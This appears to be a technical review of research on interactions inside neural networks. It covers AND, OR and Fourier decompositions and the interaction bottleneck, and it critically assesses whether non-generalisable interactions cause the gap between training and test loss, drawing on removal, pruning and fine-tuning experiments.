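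In the three-patch bird, the beak and wing have a joint effect of 1.5 when the background is masked, and of 2.8 − 1.2 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.1 when it is visible. The difference of −0.4 is the AND interaction of all three patches. In general,

Δv(i, j, S) = Σ over L⊆S of I({i,j}∪L)

This follows from writing each of the four outputs as the sum of the AND effects of its visible sets. A set that contains i but not j appears in the first two outputs, with opposite signs, so its effect cancels. The same happens to a set that contains j but not i. A set that contains neither appears in all four outputs, twice with each sign, so its effect also cancels. Only the effects of sets that contain both i and j remain.

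The interaction between i and j in a context of m variables is a sum of AND interactions of every order from 2 to m + 2. In the average over contexts of that size, an AND interaction that includes l variables besides i and j has weight (m choose l)/(n−2 choose l), the share of contexts that contain all l of them. If a network's only interactions were between pairs of patches, its pairwise interactions would be equally strong at every context size, including the largest, so a strong "high-order" interaction in this sense need not involve a complicated combination.

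### One network, two shapes

Deng and colleagues summarise a network by averaging the absolute value of I^(m)(i, j) over pairs and pictures. This pairwise strength was usually high when the context contained less than 10% or more than 90% of the variables, and low when it contained about half. The curve is U-shaped, whereas total AND strength in an untrained network is spindle-shaped.

The same outputs can produce both shapes. Suppose that the outputs for the 1,024 masked versions of a picture are nothing but independent errors of equal size. Each joint effect combines four errors, and averaging over (8 choose m) contexts divides the standard deviation by the square root of that number:

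| Context size m | Highest AND order included | Share of total AND strength at that order | Pairwise strength relative to m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.3% | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 5.0% | 35% |
| 2 | 4 | 12.5% | 19% |
| 4 | 6 | 25.0% | 12% |
| 6 | 8 | 10.7% | 19% |
| 7 | 9 | 3.4% | 35% |
| 8 | 10 | 0.5% | 100% |

Total AND strength peaks in the middle because most sets are middle-sized. Pairwise strength is averaged over contexts before the absolute value is taken, so irregular effects cancel and strength dips in the middle. Real networks are not pure noise, but neither shape is evidence of learning without a correction for the number of sets.

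### The proposed bottleneck

In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (December 2025), Deng, Ren and colleagues extended the study from image classifiers and tabular networks to vision transformers, language models and point-cloud networks. They found the U shape in every setting. It was present by epoch 10 and changed little afterwards. They conclude that networks easily learn joint effects that depend on a few other variables or on nearly all of them, but have difficulty learning those that depend on an intermediate number.

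Their proof begins with another exact decomposition of the output for the complete picture:

v(N) = v(∅) + Σ over i of [v({i}) − v(∅)] + Σ over m and i≠j of w_m I^(m)(i, j)

with w_m = (n − m − 1)/(n(n − 1)). The last sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. For the bird, the single patches contribute 1.7, pairs without context 1.0 and pairs with one context patch 0.1, which adds up to 2.8. The weight w_m falls as the context grows, so strong pairwise interactions in large contexts contribute relatively little to the output.

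A training step changes the network's weights in proportion to the gradient of the output, the list of its sensitivities to each weight. The decomposition splits this gradient into one part for each pair and context size. Each part is w_m times the average gradient of Δv over (n−2 choose m) contexts. Deng and colleagues assume that these gradients average to zero, and their 2021 proof treats them as independent. The size of the part, which they call the learning strength, is then proportional to

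F(m) = (n − m − 1)/(n(n − 1)) × 1/√(n−2 choose m)

Middle-sized contexts are the most numerous and varied, so their gradients cancel out the most. Deng and colleagues report that this curve closely matches the measured pairwise strengths.

#### Objections to the proof

In *Discovering the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) dispute the proof. They point out that with many variables, the formula gives appreciable strength only at the smallest contexts. With n = 100, for example, F at m = 49 is about 3×10⁻¹⁵ of its value at m = 0, and even at the largest context it is only 1%. By this formula, networks should be unable to learn anything that depends on a large context, yet they do well on tasks such as predicting how two proteins fit together.

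Deng and colleagues avoid such extreme values by replacing n with a smaller number, arguing that a network's features are redundant. With ten variables, the curve falls to about 6% and recovers to 11%. But this makes n adjustable, so a good match supports the theory less than it would if n were the real number of patches.

Wu and colleagues trace the error to the assumptions about the gradients, which they think depend on the context size, the data and the architecture. The assumption of independence is also doubtful because two large contexts can share most of their patches, so the network processes nearly the same picture twice.

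Measurements by Wu and colleagues are a more serious problem for the theory. In a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found that pairwise interactions were much stronger in small and large contexts than in middle ones even before training, so difficulty in learning can't have caused this pattern. Training changed the curve little. Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the small filters of convolutional networks, which combine only neighbouring pixels, but cancellation in the average could also produce it.

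The U is not universal either, and architecture evidently affects it. Wu and colleagues studied graph neural networks, which process objects such as molecules as sets of connected points. In one such network, trained to predict a property of small molecules, strength was initially concentrated in contexts of up to 30% of the atoms, but after training it was mainly in contexts of 50% to 80%. They removed atoms instead of masking them, and a small molecule has fewer atoms than a picture has patches, so there are fewer contexts to average over. *MogaNet* (2022) presents a convolutional network of the same name, designed with the bottleneck in mind, which reportedly models middle-sized contexts better than comparable networks do.

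### Training networks to avoid some interactions

The training experiments are more informative about overfitting than the U itself. Deng and colleagues change which interactions a network learns by adding a term to its loss. The term uses the quantity

Δu(r₁, r₂) = average of [v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) v(S₁)]

where S₁ is a random set containing a share r₁ of the patches, and S₂ is a larger set that contains S₁ and has a share r₂. With r₁ = 0.7 and r₂ = 1, this compares the output for the complete picture with 1.43 times the output when 70% of the patches are visible. If every patch acted separately and the fully masked output were zero, the two would be equal on average. Only joint effects make Δu differ from zero.

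In this comparison, an AND interaction of order k has a weight of about 1 − 0.7^(k−1) when there are many patches. The weight is 30% for a pair, 76% at order five and 96% at order ten.

Deng and colleagues compute Δu for each class and convert the results into probabilities. An encouraging loss trains the network to classify correctly from these probabilities alone, so it strengthens the interactions in Δu. A suppressing loss pushes the probabilities towards equality, so that the interactions carry no information about the class. The researchers trained three variants of each network:

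- **Low-order networks**, with the suppressing loss for shares 0.7 to 1.
- **Middle-order networks**, with the encouraging loss for shares 0.3 to 0.7.
- **High-order networks**, with the suppressing loss for shares 0 to 0.5.

The pairwise strengths shifted as intended.

#### Effects on overfitting and accuracy

Low-order networks fitted the training pictures less closely and had a smaller loss gap in every comparison:

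| Network and data | Training loss: low-order / normal / high-order | Loss gap: low-order / normal / high-order |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.093 / 0.004 / 0.004 | 0.384 / 0.580 / 0.761 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.059 / 0.002 / 0.002 | 0.396 / 0.507 / 0.614 |
| AlexNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.188 / 0.016 / 0.027 | 1.66 / 2.76 / 2.88 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.226 / 0.006 / 0.011 | 1.75 / 2.98 / 3.35 |

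The low-order networks also had the lowest test loss, which is the sum of the training loss and the loss gap, so their smaller gap did not come only from fitting the training data badly. For VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet, the test loss was 1.98 for the low-order network, 2.99 for the normal one and 3.36 for the high-order one.

Accuracy changed much less. In the 2021 paper, which used the same settings, low-order training raised AlexNet's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet from 56.0% to 58.7% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 88.5% to 87.0%. The VGG-16 variants were within a percentage point of each other on both datasets. A network can reduce its test loss without classifying more pictures correctly if it is less confident when it is wrong. Raising the probability of the true class from 0.01 to 0.1 halves the loss on a picture from 4.6 to 2.3, but the answer may still be wrong. The suppressing loss discourages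 confidence that depends on seeing the last 30% of the patches, so some of its benefit may come from more cautious predictions.

Still, the experiment supports the link between complexity and overfitting under both definitions, since the loss that produces low-order networks acts most strongly on high-order AND interactions. Exposure to masked pictures alone doesn't explain the smaller gap in low-order networks, because the high-order variant also processed masked pictures during training and its gap was larger than normal.

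#### Effects on robustness

Low-order networks also withstood adversarial perturbations better than the others. In five-layer networks trained on census data, accuracy under attack was 42.4% for the low-order variant, 38.2% for the normal network, 15.9% for the middle-order variant and 7.3% for the high-order one. The ranking was the same on the television-news data, but the gap was smaller, from 29.8% for the low-order variant to 22.0% for the high-order one.

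The high-order figures are identical to those in the 2021 paper, where they came from networks trained with both an encouraging loss and a suppressing loss. These networks may therefore not match the high-order networks in the comparison of loss gaps.

In another test, Deng and colleagues masked either random patches or only patches near the edges of a picture. High-order networks did much better with the edges masked, which the researchers interpret as a sign that these networks rely more on an object's overall structure. But the training could have produced this result. The high-order networks had learned to avoid drawing conclusions from interactions in random sets of up to half the patches, so they would do badly when random patches were missing.

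Wu and colleagues object to these losses because the losses require the network to make sensible predictions for pictures with missing parts. Such inputs may be unlike anything in the normal data, and removing much of a picture may change its class. The change of class is a worse problem for molecules, where removing an atom can change the property the network is supposed to predict.

### The Fourier expansion

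A third way to describe the 1,024 outputs is the Fourier, or Walsh, expansion. It replaces products of zeros and ones with products of signs. Let s be +1 for a masked patch and −1 for a visible one. Then

v = Σ over T of F(T) × (product of the signs in T)

and the degree of a term is the number of patches in T. Such a product is a parity, because it depends only on whether the number of visible patches in T is even or odd.

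An AND interaction translates into many parities. The visibility of a patch is z = (1 − s)/2, so an AND effect of size 1 among k patches is a product of k such factors. Multiplying out gives 2^k Fourier terms, each of size 2^(−k). For k = 10 there are 1,024 terms, of which 252 have degree five and one has degree ten. In the other direction, a single parity among ten patches becomes a constant and 1,023 AND effects, whose sizes double at each order and reach 1,024 at order ten.

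The bird from the earlier example therefore looks simpler in the Fourier expansion, although its outputs are the same:

| Patches in the term | Share of AND strength | Share of Fourier strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 75% |
| 2 | 42% | 22% |
| 3 | 11% | 3% |

The Fourier expansion has two practical advantages. First, the outputs determine every Fourier term, whereas the AND-OR extraction can divide the same outputs in different ways. Second, an OR interaction spreads over the same Fourier terms as an AND interaction of the same patches, and the terms are equal in size, except for the constant.

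Second, the Fourier expansion does not amplify errors at high degrees. If the outputs have independent errors with variance σ², every Fourier term has error variance σ²/2^n, whatever its degree, whereas the error variance of an AND effect doubles with each order. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the Fourier expansion for this reason, after noise had caused an earlier algorithm based on AND effects to fail. The total strength of noise at each degree still forms a spindle, because there are (n choose d) terms of degree d.

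#### Low degree and low order

Kang and colleagues conclude that networks' responses to masking are mostly sparse and low-degree. They base this on their own experiments and on earlier work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues and by Yang and Salman. A preference for low-degree functions would help explain why a few simple terms can describe a network, without assuming that the network combines patches by AND and OR.

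But low degree doesn't imply low order. For an AND interaction among eight patches, terms of degree four or lower account for 64% of the variation in the output. A network could therefore be largely low-degree and still have strong eighth-order AND interactions. Conversely, a parity of size 0.01 among ten patches changes no output by more than 0.01 but contributes 10.24 to the tenth-order AND effect. The tolerance in the AND-OR extraction can remove such a term, whereas the plain AND formula would produce a very large, complex interaction.

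### Evidence from other groups

Kang and colleagues also provide an independent test of sparsity. Computing every term is impossible for the long texts they study, so they choose masks using an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering a message from a noisy signal. Each group of masks mixes many Fourier terms. When one term dominates a mixture, they can tell which words it contains from how its sign changes between masks. The method handles inputs with about 1,000 parts, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods.

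They then predicted a model's outputs for 10,000 new random masks of each input. Their predictions accounted for up to 20% more of the variation than predictions from methods that give each word a single score. This test is stricter than the one that gave an R² of 0.997 for AND and OR interactions, which used no new masks. But it supports sparsity mainly in language models, and it applied the new masks to the same texts, not to new ones.

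*ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that large high-order Fourier terms in language models usually come with large terms for their subsets. AND and OR interactions would produce this pattern, because each one contributes Fourier terms for every subset of its variables. The finding fits the AND-OR account, but other functions could have the same structure.

Work from outside the Shanghai group also supports sparse AND effects. *Learning to Understand* (2024) uses them under their mathematical name, the Möbius transform, and produces descriptions up to twice as faithful as Shapley values with the same number of terms. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) uses the same transform to define "pure interactions" in a common framework for game-theoretic methods.

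The Shapley–Taylor index is one such method. It sets a maximum order, keeps the AND effects below that order unchanged, and divides each larger effect equally among its subsets of the maximum size. With a maximum of two, the bird's three-patch effect of −0.4 adds about −0.13 to each pair. The interaction between beak and wing falls from 1.5 to 1.37, and the total is still 2.8. This gives a shorter explanation, but it would be poorly suited to studying overfitting because it combines complex interactions with simple ones.

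### What survives a change of definition

The claim that a few terms describe most of a network's response depends least on the definition of interaction, since different groups have found it using both AND effects and Fourier terms. Which description is shorter depends on the function. A rule that requires all ten patches to be present takes one AND effect but 1,024 Fourier terms. A rule that checks whether the number of patches present is odd or even takes only two Fourier terms, a parity and a constant.

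Experiments using more than one definition support the link between complexity and overfitting, though some of the same researchers worked on both the AND and pairwise experiments. Claims about middle complexity do not hold when the definition changes. A spindle-shaped pattern and a U-shaped one can describe the same network, and both depend heavily on how many sets of variables there are. Cancellation also depends partly on the definition, since a single OR interaction becomes many offsetting effects when described using only AND interactions.

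Zhang and colleagues suggest that interactions may be more fundamental to a network's representations than individual neurons, because interactions transfer between samples and models. But transfer can't show that AND and OR are the natural units, since two networks with all the same AND effects would also have all the same Fourier terms and pairwise interactions.

The choice of definition matters when networks agree only partly. Suppose a sixth-order AND interaction is missing from the reference network. In the Fourier expansion, 78% of its strength lies at degrees two to four and less than 2% at degree six, so the failure to transfer would appear mainly among simpler terms. Repeating the transfer test with Fourier terms would show whether transfer still declines at high orders when errors no longer grow with order.

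## Do non-generalisable interactions cause the gap between training and test loss?

Non-generalisable interactions probably account for part of the gap between training and test loss, but no experiment has yet isolated them as its cause. The most direct attempt subtracts them from a network's output and recalculates both losses. The gap shrinks, though the way the experiment selects the interactions may favour that result.

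### Removing interactions from the output

The experiment appears in the first version of the work on three training phases, by He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN*. The later version omits it. For each picture, they write the log odds of the true class as

v = b + salient effects that transfer + salient effects that do not transfer + weak effects

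where b is the output for the fully masked picture. As before, an effect transfers if a reference network trained on the test data has a salient effect of the same sign for the same patches. Leaving out the salient effects that do not transfer gives a new score ṽ, and the new loss is log(1 + e^(−ṽ)).

The table shows an invented case in which this removes the whole gap:

| | Training picture | Test picture |
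|---|---|---|
| Effects that do not transfer | +2.5 and −1.0 | +1.5 and −1.5 |
| Everything else | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Score | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Loss | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Score after removal | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Loss after removal | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The effects that do not transfer are about equally strong in both pictures. Most of them happen to be positive in the training picture, so they add 1.5 to its score, but in the test picture they cancel out.

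He and colleagues ran the experiment on two VGGs and two ResNets trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a VGG-16 trained on bird photographs, and four language models that classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The gap shrank considerably, mainly because the training loss rose, while the test loss hardly changed. They plot the losses but do not state how much of the gap remained. The paper also reads like an early draft. They place the proof of their formula in "Appendix xx" and say that none of the tested models had more than a billion parameters, although Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.1-8B are among them.

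The result could have been different, because the matching identity guarantees that the effects add up to the score but not that the training pictures' advantage lies in the effects that fail to transfer. A network could have memorised its training pictures by strengthening effects that the reference network shares. For example, a single patch that adds 3.0 in the target network and 0.5 in the reference network passes the test, so its whole effect of 3.0 stays in the score. This kind of memorisation would still be there after the removal and may explain any gap that remained.

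### How much does a smaller gap prove?

A smaller gap is weak evidence by itself, because removing almost anything from the score can shrink the gap. If every interaction were removed, the network would have no information about the picture. With 200 classes, it might then give each class a probability of 1/200. Every training and test picture would have a loss of 5.3, so the gap would be zero even though the classifier would be useless.

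Removing only some of the interactions can have a similar effect. Suppose a network gives every training picture a score of 4, 70% of test pictures a score of 4, and the other 30% a score of −4. The training loss is 0.02 and the test loss is 1.22. Halving every score, which is roughly what removing a random half of the interactions would do, changes the losses to 0.13 and 0.73. The gap falls from 1.20 to 0.60, even though nobody checked whether any of the interactions generalise.

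In that example the test loss falls a lot, whereas He and colleagues found that it hardly changed, so simple shrinkage doesn't reproduce their result. A useful control would be to remove randomly chosen interactions with the same orders and strengths as the non-transferring ones. This would measure how much of the change comes from removing interactions, whether or not they transfer.

Removing the non-transferring interactions barely changed the test loss, though it should have lowered it if they were pure noise on new pictures. Suppose a test picture would have a score of 1.5 without noise, and noise moves the score to 0 or 3 with equal probability. The noise then raises the average loss from 0.20 to 0.37. Either the noise was small, or the removal also took out useful effects, which offset the gain from removing noise. The second possibility is realistic because valid interactions can fail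 the transfer test.

So the experiment mostly takes away an advantage that the overfitted network had on its training pictures, without making it a better classifier. This fits the part of training in which training loss falls and test loss stays level. It fits less well with the cases in which test loss rises, because removing interactions that made predictions on new pictures worse should improve those predictions.

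### The reference network has already trained on the test pictures

The main weakness of the experiment is that the reference network has trained on the test pictures but not on the target network's training pictures. It usually gives the true labels of the test pictures high scores, and it gets more of the training pictures wrong. The reference network's effects are therefore more likely to be positive on the test pictures, so a positive effect in the target network is more likely to have a match on those pictures.

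This difference could produce the reported pattern even in a network that does not overfit. Suppose that the target network has positive effects totalling 6 and negative effects totalling −3 on every picture, whether or not it trained on that picture. Its score is always 3 and its loss is always 0.05. The shares of effects that pass are invented:

| | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|
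| Positive effects that pass | 40% | 60% |
| Negative effects that pass | 40% | 30% |
| Score after removal | 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2 | 3.6 − 0.9 = 2.7 |
| Loss after removal | 0.26 | 0.07 |

The training loss rises by 0.21 and the test loss by only 0.02, even though the target network does not overfit. In a network that does overfit, the same bias would remove part of the gap between training and test loss. The size of the bias in the real experiment is unknown.

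Three separate sets of pictures would solve the problem. The first would train the target network, the second would train the reference network, and the third would be used only to measure the test loss. Researchers would then calculate both losses on pictures that the reference network was not trained on. If removing the non-generalisable interactions still raised the loss much more on the first set than on the third, the difference would have to come from the target network.

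Most of the material for this control already exists. Zhang and colleagues compared two VGG-16 networks in August 2026, and neither had trained on the validation pictures of Tiny-ImageNet. One could therefore apply the removal to the target network's half of the training pictures and to the validation pictures without training anything new. Zhang and colleagues used the two networks only to measure transfer. They report a "strong association" between overfitting and the learning of middle- and high-order interactions, a more cautious conclusion than that of He and colleagues, who call non-generalisable interactions the "fundamental cause".

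### Changing the score without changing the network

Even with that control, the experiment would show which part of the score contains the gap, but not how the gap arose. The subtraction doesn't change the network's weights, and no actual network produces the filtered scores. Calculating them also requires the true label, so they can't be used to classify a new picture. To show that the interactions cause the gap in the usual sense, researchers would have to prevent a network from learning them and find that its gap is smaller.

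Some training experiments come close to testing this. The order-modulating losses of Deng and colleagues weakened complex interactions and reduced the gap, but they target complexity, whether or not an interaction generalises. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) uses a broader penalty, on any departure from a sum of separate contributions by each variable, in networks for tabular data. On a dataset about wine, penalised networks had lower error than an unpenalised network for all ten random starts, over a tenfold range of penalty strengths. On a dataset about concrete, the improvement was marginal and occurred only with the weakest penalty. These were the two datasets on which purely additive models already did better than an ordinary network. Interactions can evidently do harm when a task hardly needs them, but this penalty does not separate the harmful ones from the rest.

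A preliminary experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to testing the causal claim. They trained two networks together from different random starting weights and penalised interactions that did not transfer between them. They did this for both VGG-16 and AlexNet, using only training images from Tiny-ImageNet. They could later remove more weights from the penalised networks than from ordinary ones without reducing accuracy.

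This experiment changes the right thing, but Li and colleagues compare accuracy after pruning, not the gap between training and test loss. Both networks also learn from the same images, so the penalty discourages interactions peculiar to one training run. If both networks memorise an image in the same way, the penalty does not discourage the interactions they share. Reporting the penalised networks' training and test losses before pruning would be simple and would test the causal claim better than subtraction can.

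### Pruning a trained network

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues (September 2026) also changed the network itself. They trained ResNet-56 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, then pruned them with DepGraph, which removes groups of interdependent weights together. They removed 1.2% to 50.2% of ResNet-56's weights and 3.6% to 99.2% of VGG-19's, and did not train the networks further after pruning.

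At each level of pruning, they calculated how much of the original interaction strength was left:

ρ_low = strength of preserved interactions of orders 1 to 3 / strength of all original interactions of orders 1 to 3

ρ_high is the corresponding measure for orders four and above. Both sums use the original strength of each interaction, so an effect that shrinks from 2.0 to 0.1 counts as fully preserved if 0.1 exceeds the threshold. Li and colleagues also calculated the offsetting ratio κ, which is 1 when the removed interactions cancel completely.

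The results fall into three phases:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights removed, ResNet-56 | up to 14.6% | up to 39.7% | up to 50.2% |
| Weights removed, VGG-19 | up to 59.8% | up to 77.4% | up to 99.2% |
| Test accuracy | stays near 92.1% | falls to about 10.3% | stays near 10.0% |
| Low-order strength preserved (ρ_low) | 0.82 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| High-order strength preserved (ρ_high) | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
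| Offsetting ratio (κ) | 0.96 | 0.75 | comparatively low |

On CIFAR-10, an accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing. In the first phase, the networks lost about 70% of the strength of their high-order interactions and 18% of the strength of their low-order interactions without becoming noticeably less accurate. In the second phase, accuracy collapsed and the low-order interactions lost most of their remaining strength.

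#### Which parts of the result are arithmetic?

Some of this pattern follows from the matching identity. When all interactions are counted, the change in the score equals the sum of the changes in the interactions. If pruning barely changes the scores, the interactions it removes must nearly cancel, either among themselves or against interactions that emerge or change in strength. A high offsetting ratio is therefore unsurprising while accuracy holds.

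The collapse has a similar explanation. A network that only guesses probably gives much the same output whether patches are visible or masked, so it has few sizeable effects of any order. If so, the loss of accuracy and the loss of low-order interactions are the same change measured in two ways. Li and colleagues call the removal of low-order interactions that do not cancel "the direct cause" of the decline, but this evidence does not support so strong a claim.

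The early loss of high-order interactions is a real finding, because the identity does not determine which orders disappear first. But high-order effects are the most sensitive to small irregularities in the outputs, so almost any disturbance might remove them first. Adding random noise to the weights, just weak enough to leave accuracy intact, would show whether the early loss is specific to pruning.

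#### Pruning one part at a time

Li and colleagues also pruned single parts of ten larger models: three ResNets, three vision transformers and four language models. They either skipped one block of layers or removed a random 3% to 15% of the dimensions of the network's internal features. They then compared changes that raised the test loss substantially with changes that did not:

| | Small rise in test loss | Large rise in test loss |
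|---|---|---|
| Low-order strength preserved | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| High-order strength preserved | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Offsetting ratio of removed interactions | 0.92 | 0.8 |
| Transferable strength removed | 10% | 35% |

Harmless and harmful pruning both destroyed most of the high-order strength, so that measure hardly separates the two. Reductions in low-order and transferable strength separate them better. The researchers set the threshold for harm separately for each model, however, which makes the distinction somewhat flexible. A rise of 0.3 in test loss counted as large for the biggest vision transformer, whose threshold was 0.25, but a rise of 0.9 counted as small for the middle-sized one, whose threshold was 1.00.

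#### Accuracy and overfitting

Pruning provides better evidence about which interactions accuracy depends on than about what causes overfitting. Interactions that are unnecessary for test accuracy would be responsible for the gap only if they had also lowered the training loss, and they may not have. The reference networks for ResNet-56 and VGG-19 do not supply the missing evidence, because they were not trained on the test images.

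The training and test losses of the pruned networks could still provide the missing evidence. At the end of the first phase, ResNet-56 has lost most of its high-order strength but almost none of its test accuracy. If the lost interactions caused the gap, its training loss should have risen towards its test loss. This comparison would improve on the removal experiment because it would use a real network's outputs and would not need a reference network to choose which interactions to remove. The result would be harder to interpret because the network also lost 18% of its low-order strength and may have gained new interactions during pruning.

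Li and colleagues cite the first version of He and colleagues' paper, the one that contains the removal experiment, for the three phases of training and the definition of a generalisable interaction. They do not repeat that experiment.

### Fine-tuning language models

The fine-tuning study that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026 partly tests this explanation outside vision. They fine-tuned five language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on datasets of emotions in online comments, legal questions and general instructions. In the short first stage, before the late growth of complex interactions described earlier, the models mainly lost interactions. The lost interactions were mostly high-order, cancelled almost completely and hardly ever transferred. Zhang and colleagues then recalculated the test loss using only one group of interactions at a time. Interactions that had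 lasted from the start gave a lower loss than those that had disappeared, and new interactions that appeared early gave a lower loss than those that appeared late. This is consistent with late interactions contributing little to predictions on new text, but without the matching training losses it can't show that they cause the gap. The reference models had also trained on the same data, so they could share memorised interactions with the target models. The timing may also have a simpler explanation. On the emotion data, the first 1,000 steps use 64,000 examples, which is about one pass through the 58,000 comments, so the later stage is roughly when the models start to see the same text again.

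### Early stopping

Researchers have proposed using interactions to decide when to stop training. Zhang and colleagues describe interactions as a "more principled criterion" for stopping fine-tuning, and He and colleagues say that their analysis can accurately identify when overfitting begins. Neither paper compares the proposal with the usual method of stopping when the loss on held-out validation data no longer falls.

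That comparison matters because much of the evidence already uses the loss gap. *Two-Phase Dynamics* ends its first phase at the epoch when the gap opens, so the phase boundary can't count as a successful prediction of that epoch. Stopping training there would usually be too early, since the test loss often keeps falling for some time. A better place to stop is the start of the last phase described by He and colleagues, when new interactions almost stop transferring. But the test loss levels off at about the same time, and validation loss measures that directly.

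The usual method takes much less computation. Checking 10,000 validation pictures takes 10,000 forward passes, while extracting the interactions of 200 pictures with ten variables each takes 204,800, and the transfer test also requires a reference network. In the fine-tuning study, extraction took 30 to 50 seconds per input, so 100 inputs would take between 50 and 83 minutes for each saved version of the model. The transfer test doesn't save data either, because the reference network has to learn from examples that could otherwise have been used for validation or training.

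Interactions could still be useful if they revealed overfitting earlier than validation loss does, or needed fewer labelled examples. A stopping rule based only on their order would need no reference network and might work when validation data are scarce. To test such a rule, researchers could train many networks, stop each one once by the rule and once by validation loss, and compare the two versions on a third set of pictures. Both methods should have the same number of labelled pictures, including any used to train a reference network.

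### Flagging overfitted images

A second proposed use is to find individual pictures on which a network relies on complicated, offsetting interactions. Validation loss can't identify them because it is an average over many pictures. The appropriate baseline is the loss or confidence on each picture, which takes a single forward pass to compute.

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2025 that confusing samples and high-loss pictures are partly different groups. The flag could therefore identify pictures that the network classifies confidently but for fragile reasons. They did not test whether the flagged pictures are the ones on which the network later fails. An experiment could take pictures that the network classifies with equal confidence but that have different average orders, change them slightly, for example with a small crop or a shift in brightness, and count how often the prediction changes.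 If predictions changed no more often for the flagged pictures than for the others, the flag would add no information beyond confidence.

The method also needs the true label, because the usual output is the log odds of the true class. For a new picture without a label, one would have to use the predicted class instead. Interactions that support a wrong prediction might differ from those that support a correct one, so results for labelled test pictures may not hold for unlabelled ones.

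The flag could help find wrong labels among training pictures, since networks use more complex interactions for mislabelled pictures. This is easy to test by changing some labels on purpose, ranking the pictures by average order and by their loss early in training, and counting the wrong labels near the top of each ranking. Extracting the interactions would be worthwhile only if it revealed mislabelled pictures that the loss had missed.
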